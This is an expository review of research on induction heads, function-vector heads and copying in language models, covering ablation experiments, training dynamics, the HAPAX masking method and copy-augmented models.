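Many researchers have thought that induction heads are also the main reason models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested this against another explanation, function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. Suppose a prompt lists "Norway: Oslo" and "Japan: Tokyo" and ends with "Peru:". The answer, Lima, isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. But a head that represents the task "give the capital" could help the model retrieve Lima from its weights.

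The function-vector score measures this effect directly:

1. Run the model on correct prompts for a task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from the correct prompts.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. They ablated 1% to 20% of the heads, ranked by either induction or function-vector score, and compared the results with ablating random heads. The few-shot test used 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. None of these tasks had been used to compute the function-vector scores. They measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile.

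Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores are still correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A head at the 92nd percentile is in the top 8%, so ablating the top 10% of induction heads also removes it. Without a correction, some of the harm from losing function-vector heads would count as harm from losing induction heads.

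To correct for this, Yin and Steinhardt skipped the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy by about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. Sabry and Belz made no such correction, which may partly explain why they found a larger effect.

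The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues found a strong effect in small models, but they studied different models, removed one head at a time and kept the attention weights fixed. The smallest Pythia model has only 48 heads, so 2% is about one head, and skipping a single head could matter a lot.

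The correction leaves in place any head that both copies and represents the task, so it captures the contribution of the other induction heads but not the full contribution of copying. A ranking by prefix-matching score can also miss concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

Training history may explain why the two scores are correlated. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell, but no induction head had earlier been a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which some heads move on to representing tasks. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with another mechanism. But ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a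 lot of harm, which is hard to explain if their main function depends on induction.

### Harm that grows with the context

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated these ablations over longer texts. They compared three models, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- The dense model is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters.
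- The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four until it had 36.
- The looped model has 28 layers and runs eight of them twice, which also makes 36 steps.

The researchers ablated 51 of the 576 heads (9%) and measured how much the loss increased at each position up to 4,096 in 10,000 educational web pages. In the looped model, they counted a head separately each time it ran. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text, and used averages from few-shot prompts only for the few-shot tests.

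In all three models, the harm from ablating induction heads increased with position, while the harm from ablating function-vector heads levelled off. Function-vector heads mattered more near the start of a text, apart from the first few tokens. Induction heads overtook them later in the text in the grown and looped models, but not in the dense model.

We would expect a growing effect from copying. It also means that the average harm depends on the length of the test. A test on 512-token texts would leave out the positions where the grown and looped models depended most on induction heads. The token-loss difference has the same limitation, because Kapl and colleagues averaged the loss over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510, which leaves out the last 3,586 positions.

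The score alone can also be misleading in the dense model. Ablating induction heads lowered it more than ablating function-vector heads did, even though the latter raised the loss more over most of the text. The function-vector heads have a similar effect at the early and late positions, so their effect largely cancels out in the score, as in the invented example of heads that help equally everywhere.

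By ablating larger shares of the heads, Kapl and colleagues found that the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the dense model did, both for few-shot answers and for the token-loss difference. In the grown model, ten of the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores were descended from two early heads. Removing a few of them may leave similar copies in place, which could be why the greater dependence appeared only in larger ablations. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

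### From loss to points of accuracy

All these experiments measure how much a trained model depends on certain heads. The drop in performance after an ablation can be smaller than copying's contribution if backup heads compensate, or larger if the ablated heads also serve other functions. The drop is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what copying contributes, and it doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had been trained without these heads.

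A rise in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in accuracy. The loss can rise a lot without changing the model's first choice. But if an ablation lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.45 to 0.43 and another token has 0.44, the prediction becomes wrong even though the loss rises by only 0.05 nats. Few-shot accuracy isn't a substitute for next-token accuracy either, because it covers only the answers to specially written prompts.

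To measure the effect in percentage points of accuracy, researchers have to compare the model's top predictions before and after the ablation. Suppose that, over 10,000 tokens, ablating induction heads makes 260 correct predictions wrong and 60 wrong ones right, so accuracy falls by 2.0 points. If ablating random heads lowers it by 0.5 points on average, the extra loss is 1.5 points. Counting the changes separately at repeated-bigram positions would show how much of that loss occurs where exact copying was possible.

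Even this figure would leave out many copied tokens that the weights also make likely, such as those in common phrases. Similarly, adding copying to an n-gram table does not improve accuracy on tokens that the table already predicts correctly.

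## Training with and without a reason to copy

To find out how a model would have developed without copying, researchers have to change its training, because ablating heads in a finished model can't show this. They either remove the reward for copying or make copying easier to learn, then compare the result with ordinary training, in which models learn simpler statistics before they learn to copy.

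### Simple statistics come first

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on random sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. The probabilities of the next symbol depended only on the current one and, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments, were new for every sequence.

A two-layer model went through three stages. At first, it gave every symbol the same probability. It then predicted symbols according to how often they had occurred in the sequence so far, and improved only slightly for a long time. Finally, its loss dropped rapidly as it switched to counting which symbols had followed the current one. After the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, the three strategies give these probabilities:

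| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All symbols equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Frequency so far | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| What followed the current symbol | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last row adds one to each count, which gives the best estimate for this kind of data. Frequency alone favours A, although A has never followed A in this sequence.

By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in the two-head circuit. A one-layer model never made the final switch. The frequency stage seems to delay learning. Models that Edelman and colleagues trained on sequences with uninformative frequencies learned to count successors sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

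*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training pauses at the simpler strategies. Suppose "sat" follows "red cat" 90% of the time and "old cat" 10% of the time, and the two phrases are equally common. A model that uses only the word "cat" does best by giving "sat" a probability of 50%. This is too low after "red cat" and too high after "old cat", but the errors cancel out on average, so a small change to the prediction after "cat" brings no improvement. To do better, the model needs one head to record the word before "cat" and a later head to use that record. Neither head helps without the other, so training has almost no signal to start building them.

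Varre and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, approaches zero at these partial solutions as the sequences get longer and the attention gets sharper. They also trained such a model on sequences of 32 symbols in which each symbol depended on the two before it. The loss levelled off while both first-layer heads attended to the previous symbol, then fell when one of them began attending to the symbol before that. The proof assumes infinitely long sequences and doesn't describe how training leaves a plateau.

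Models trained on real text also learn the statistics of their training corpus, in a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined 1,418 checkpoints, or saved versions, of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to about 78,000 words with n-gram statistics from its training corpus. The correlation peaked first for the frequency of single words, then for two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. Mamba and RWKV, two architectures without standard attention, showed the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on attention heads.

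Word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities. The fit was this good only early in training, when the models mostly followed word frequency. It later fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above 50%. The models also had very little to copy, because the context for each word was a single sentence and Michaelov and colleagues left out sentences with any capitalized word after the first, which excludes most names. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a model copies in a longer text.

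### The sudden arrival of induction heads

In ordinary language models, induction heads form quickly, early in training, as the loss drops sharply. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the Pile, and the prefix-matching scores of 12 of its 128 heads rose quickly above 0.8 and later fell back. Of several abilities the researchers tracked, copying random tokens improved first, just as the loss dropped. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads that copy from the context formed only after a model had learned n-gram statistics from its corpus.

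The timing is surprisingly predictable. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the training step at which the best prefix-matching score starts to rise:

step = 574,000 / (B<sup>0.37</sup> × C<sup>0.62</sup>)

where B is the number of sequences the model processes in each step and C is their length in tokens. The formula doesn't include the size of the model, because size did not improve the prediction for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in the Pythia models, it gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads appeared in those models after about 1,000 steps, since the formula predicts only the start of the rise.

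Repetition in the training text affects how strong induction heads become but has little effect on when they form. Aoyama and colleagues selected training passages to vary the proportion that contained a repeated pair of tokens. The higher the proportion, the stronger the best induction head. At 30%, no induction heads formed.

Olsson and colleagues noticed that models also become much better at using their context during this short period. They hypothesized that induction heads underlie in-context learning broadly, meaning a model's ability to pick up patterns and tasks from its context without changing its weights. If so, a model that never goes through the sudden change should also be poor at tasks whose answers it can't copy. The two abilities could still have separate causes, so testing the hypothesis requires preventing one of them from developing.

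### HAPAX: training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did this with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It leaves repeated-bigram positions out of the training loss. For a text of tokens x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the set of masked positions is

M = { j : (x<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>) = (x<sub>j−1</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) for some i with 1 < i < j }

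and the loss is the average over the set U of all other positions:

loss = −(1 / |U|) Σ<sub>j in U</sub> ln P(x<sub>j</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>j−1</sub>)

In the running example, "the red cat sat . the old cat ran . the red cat sat", the last four tokens are in M. The model still receives them as context, but predicting them correctly does not lower its training loss.

The researchers trained a HAPAX model and an ordinary one, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. HAPAX masked 31.7% of the tokens. For the first 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, they also trained a control model with the same number of positions masked at random. At that point, they tested the models on sequences of 25 random tokens that then repeat:

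| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions masked | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Masking random positions had almost no effect on copying, so the choice of positions must have caused the drop. Some copying remained with HAPAX. At the end of training, its accuracy on this test was about two thirds lower than the ordinary model's. One head also reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, but it developed gradually, over 1,800 steps.

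Some of the remaining prefix matching may come from previous-token heads, which also have other uses, such as assembling words from several tokens. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer with such a head into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Later heads can therefore match prefixes slightly even without training.

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly, but the models learned other ways to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. When they penalized attention to the token that induction would copy, the model learned to get the same information from the next position. When they repeatedly reset the strongest induction heads in a smaller model, it ended up with about three times as many as usual.

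### Few-shot tasks without the sudden change

To test the hypothesis about in-context learning, Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that require a new answer for each question, such as naming a country's capital or forming the past tense of a verb. Each prompt contained five worked examples. In some tasks, the right answer can still occur among the examples by chance, because there are only a few possible answers. The researchers therefore ran a second version that excluded examples with the same answer as the question. The average accuracies at the end of training, in percent, were:

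| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
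| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Both models began to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training, although only the ordinary model went through the sudden change. This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning in general depends on that change. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them lowered its accuracy on these tasks.

The HAPAX model's lead in the last two columns is harder to interpret. The second version of the test excludes the right answer from the examples, which removes the benefit of copying but also gives an advantage to a model that avoids repeating its context, because every answer shown there is wrong. On a task about the sentiment of a passage, this exclusion lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% but raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. The ordinary model probably copied answers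 from the examples, while the HAPAX model avoided them.

Tasks in which the answer rarely occurs among the examples are more informative. For the past tense and plurals, each model's accuracy was the same in both versions. The HAPAX model formed 78.2% of past tenses and 76.6% of plurals correctly, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the ordinary model. It did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks that require copying, such as repeating the first of three listed words, where its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9%.

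In two additional pairs of training runs, the token-loss difference reached 0.45 nats in the ordinary models at step 1,600, but stayed near zero in the HAPAX models and then became negative. A negative value means the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. We would expect this if the model avoided repeating pairs, because more pairs have occurred by the 500th token. When Şahin and colleagues counted only texts in which neither token completed a repeated pair, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one. The sudden rise in this measure during ordinary training therefore mostly reflects copying.

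The main comparison used one random seed, meaning one set of starting weights and one order of the data, for each kind of training. The additional runs used two other seeds and showed the same pattern, but on different hardware and with different numerical precision. The pattern also held in a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, where the HAPAX model scored 25.2% on the 34 tasks and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. Every HAPAX model retained some copying, so these experiments don't rule out that a little copying is enough for few-shot learning to develop.

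A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This reduced copying further but lowered accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. It masked 52.5% of the tokens, and the researchers ran no control that masked as many positions at random, so the drop may come from the lost training signal rather than the weaker copying.

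### Why the loss gap is not copying's share

At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss was 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's. Some of this gap comes from HAPAX's penalty on copying rather than from losing the ability to copy.

HAPAX masks a position in the loss if the actual next token has already followed the current one in this context. A one-token copy rule is therefore always wrong at the remaining positions. In the running example, the rule makes a prediction at six positions. HAPAX masks the four where an earlier successor is right, which leaves "old" after "the" and "ran" after "cat". The model can lower its training loss by giving less probability to any token that has already followed the current one.

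Şahin and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the HAPAX model learned to avoid copying. When they repeated passages from Wikipedia instead of random tokens, the model's accuracy on the second copy fell as training continued. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six still found the match but made the right token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Here is an invented example of how avoidance can increase the loss at one repeated-bigram position:

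| Model | Probability of the true token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from the context | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Uses only corpus statistics | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Avoids repeating a pair | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The first and last models differ by 4.39 nats. The inability to copy accounts for only 0.98 nats of this, and avoidance accounts for the other 3.41.

We can't divide the real gap in this way, but we can estimate its size on repeated pairs. If 31.7% of the validation tokens complete repeated pairs and the two models do equally well on all the others, the extra loss on repeated pairs is 1.09 / 0.317, or about 3.4 nats. The HAPAX model therefore gave those tokens roughly one thirtieth of the probability that the other model did. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that even rare tokens were only 2.2 nats easier to predict at a second mention if the token before them also repeated. Most repeated pairs are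 common ones that corpus statistics help to predict, so a model that only lacked copying should lose less than 2.2 nats on them. Avoidance probably accounts for a large part of the 1.09 nats.

A cleaner experiment would keep just enough repeated pairs in the loss that the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is correct as often as corpus statistics predict. Training would then reward neither copying nor avoiding it. It would also help to report next-token accuracy on ordinary text, which the comparison of losses doesn't provide.

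### Copy-Paste Language Models: making copying easier

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, made the opposite change. They added a component to the end of a transformer that can copy any token from the context directly into the prediction. Like an attention head, it gives each position so far a weight, and the probability of copying a token is the total weight of the positions where it occurs. The final prediction combines this with the model's usual output:

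P(v) = (1 − λ) × P<sub>usual</sub>(v) + λ × P<sub>copy</sub>(v), with λ = c × (1 − s)

Here v is a possible next token, c is the probability the model gives to a special "copy" token, and s is the weight on an extra position that stands for "nothing here to copy". For example, if λ is 0.5 and "sat" has probability 0.1 in the usual output and 0.8 in the copying component, its combined probability is 0.45. The model learns when to copy through ordinary next-token training, with no separate reward for copying.

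The new component took over much of the copying that induction heads do in ordinary models. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, Godey and Artzi counted heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 on a random sequence of 64 tokens written twice. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads, while models with the copying component had only 4. The models with the component still copied better. When 1,024 random tokens were written twice, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 nats from random guessing. The corresponding model with the component predicted the second copy almost perfectly. Counting induction heads would therefore wrongly suggest that models with the component copy worse, because the count leaves out the component that does most of their copying.

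The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. For full-attention models with 135 million parameters, trained on educational web pages, the losses were:

| Model | Validation loss (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.794 | – |
| With the copying component | 2.763 | −0.031 |
| With the component, but its training signal blocked from the rest of the model | 2.786 | −0.008 |

The improvement is small but reliable. In three pairs of runs with different seeds, the component lowered perplexity by an average of 0.50, while perplexity varied by only about 0.03 between seeds. At 1.7 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity on 100 documents from 9.17 to 9.06, which is a drop in loss of 0.012 nats. The benefit was larger, 0.043 nats, for a model whose attention heads were limited to the last 256 tokens, because copying over longer distances could help it more.

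Only about a quarter of even these small gains remained when the researchers prevented the copying component from influencing how the rest of the network learned, so the gains don't measure the value of copying. They attribute the rest of the improvement to a better training signal. The model's output layer turns a vector of 576 numbers into logits for 49,152 tokens, and over 99% of the signal's strength is lost when it passes back through that layer during training. The copying component chooses among at most 2,048 positions, so more of the signal gets through. Predictions improved even where the model gave almost no probability to copying, as we would expect if the whole network had learned better.

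Godey and Artzi tested this explanation with models that read text one byte at a time. With only 257 possible symbols, the output layer no longer loses the signal in this way. These models used the copying component about as much as before, but their loss did not improve.

The researchers also tried adding copying to finished models without further training. Their program looked for earlier positions where the model's internal vector was similar to the current one and proposed the tokens that had followed them. The best weight for these proposals was at most 0.2%, and the full-attention model's perplexity stayed at 9.17. A trained transformer can already copy from its context, so a second source of copied tokens adds little, even if the model relies heavily on copying.
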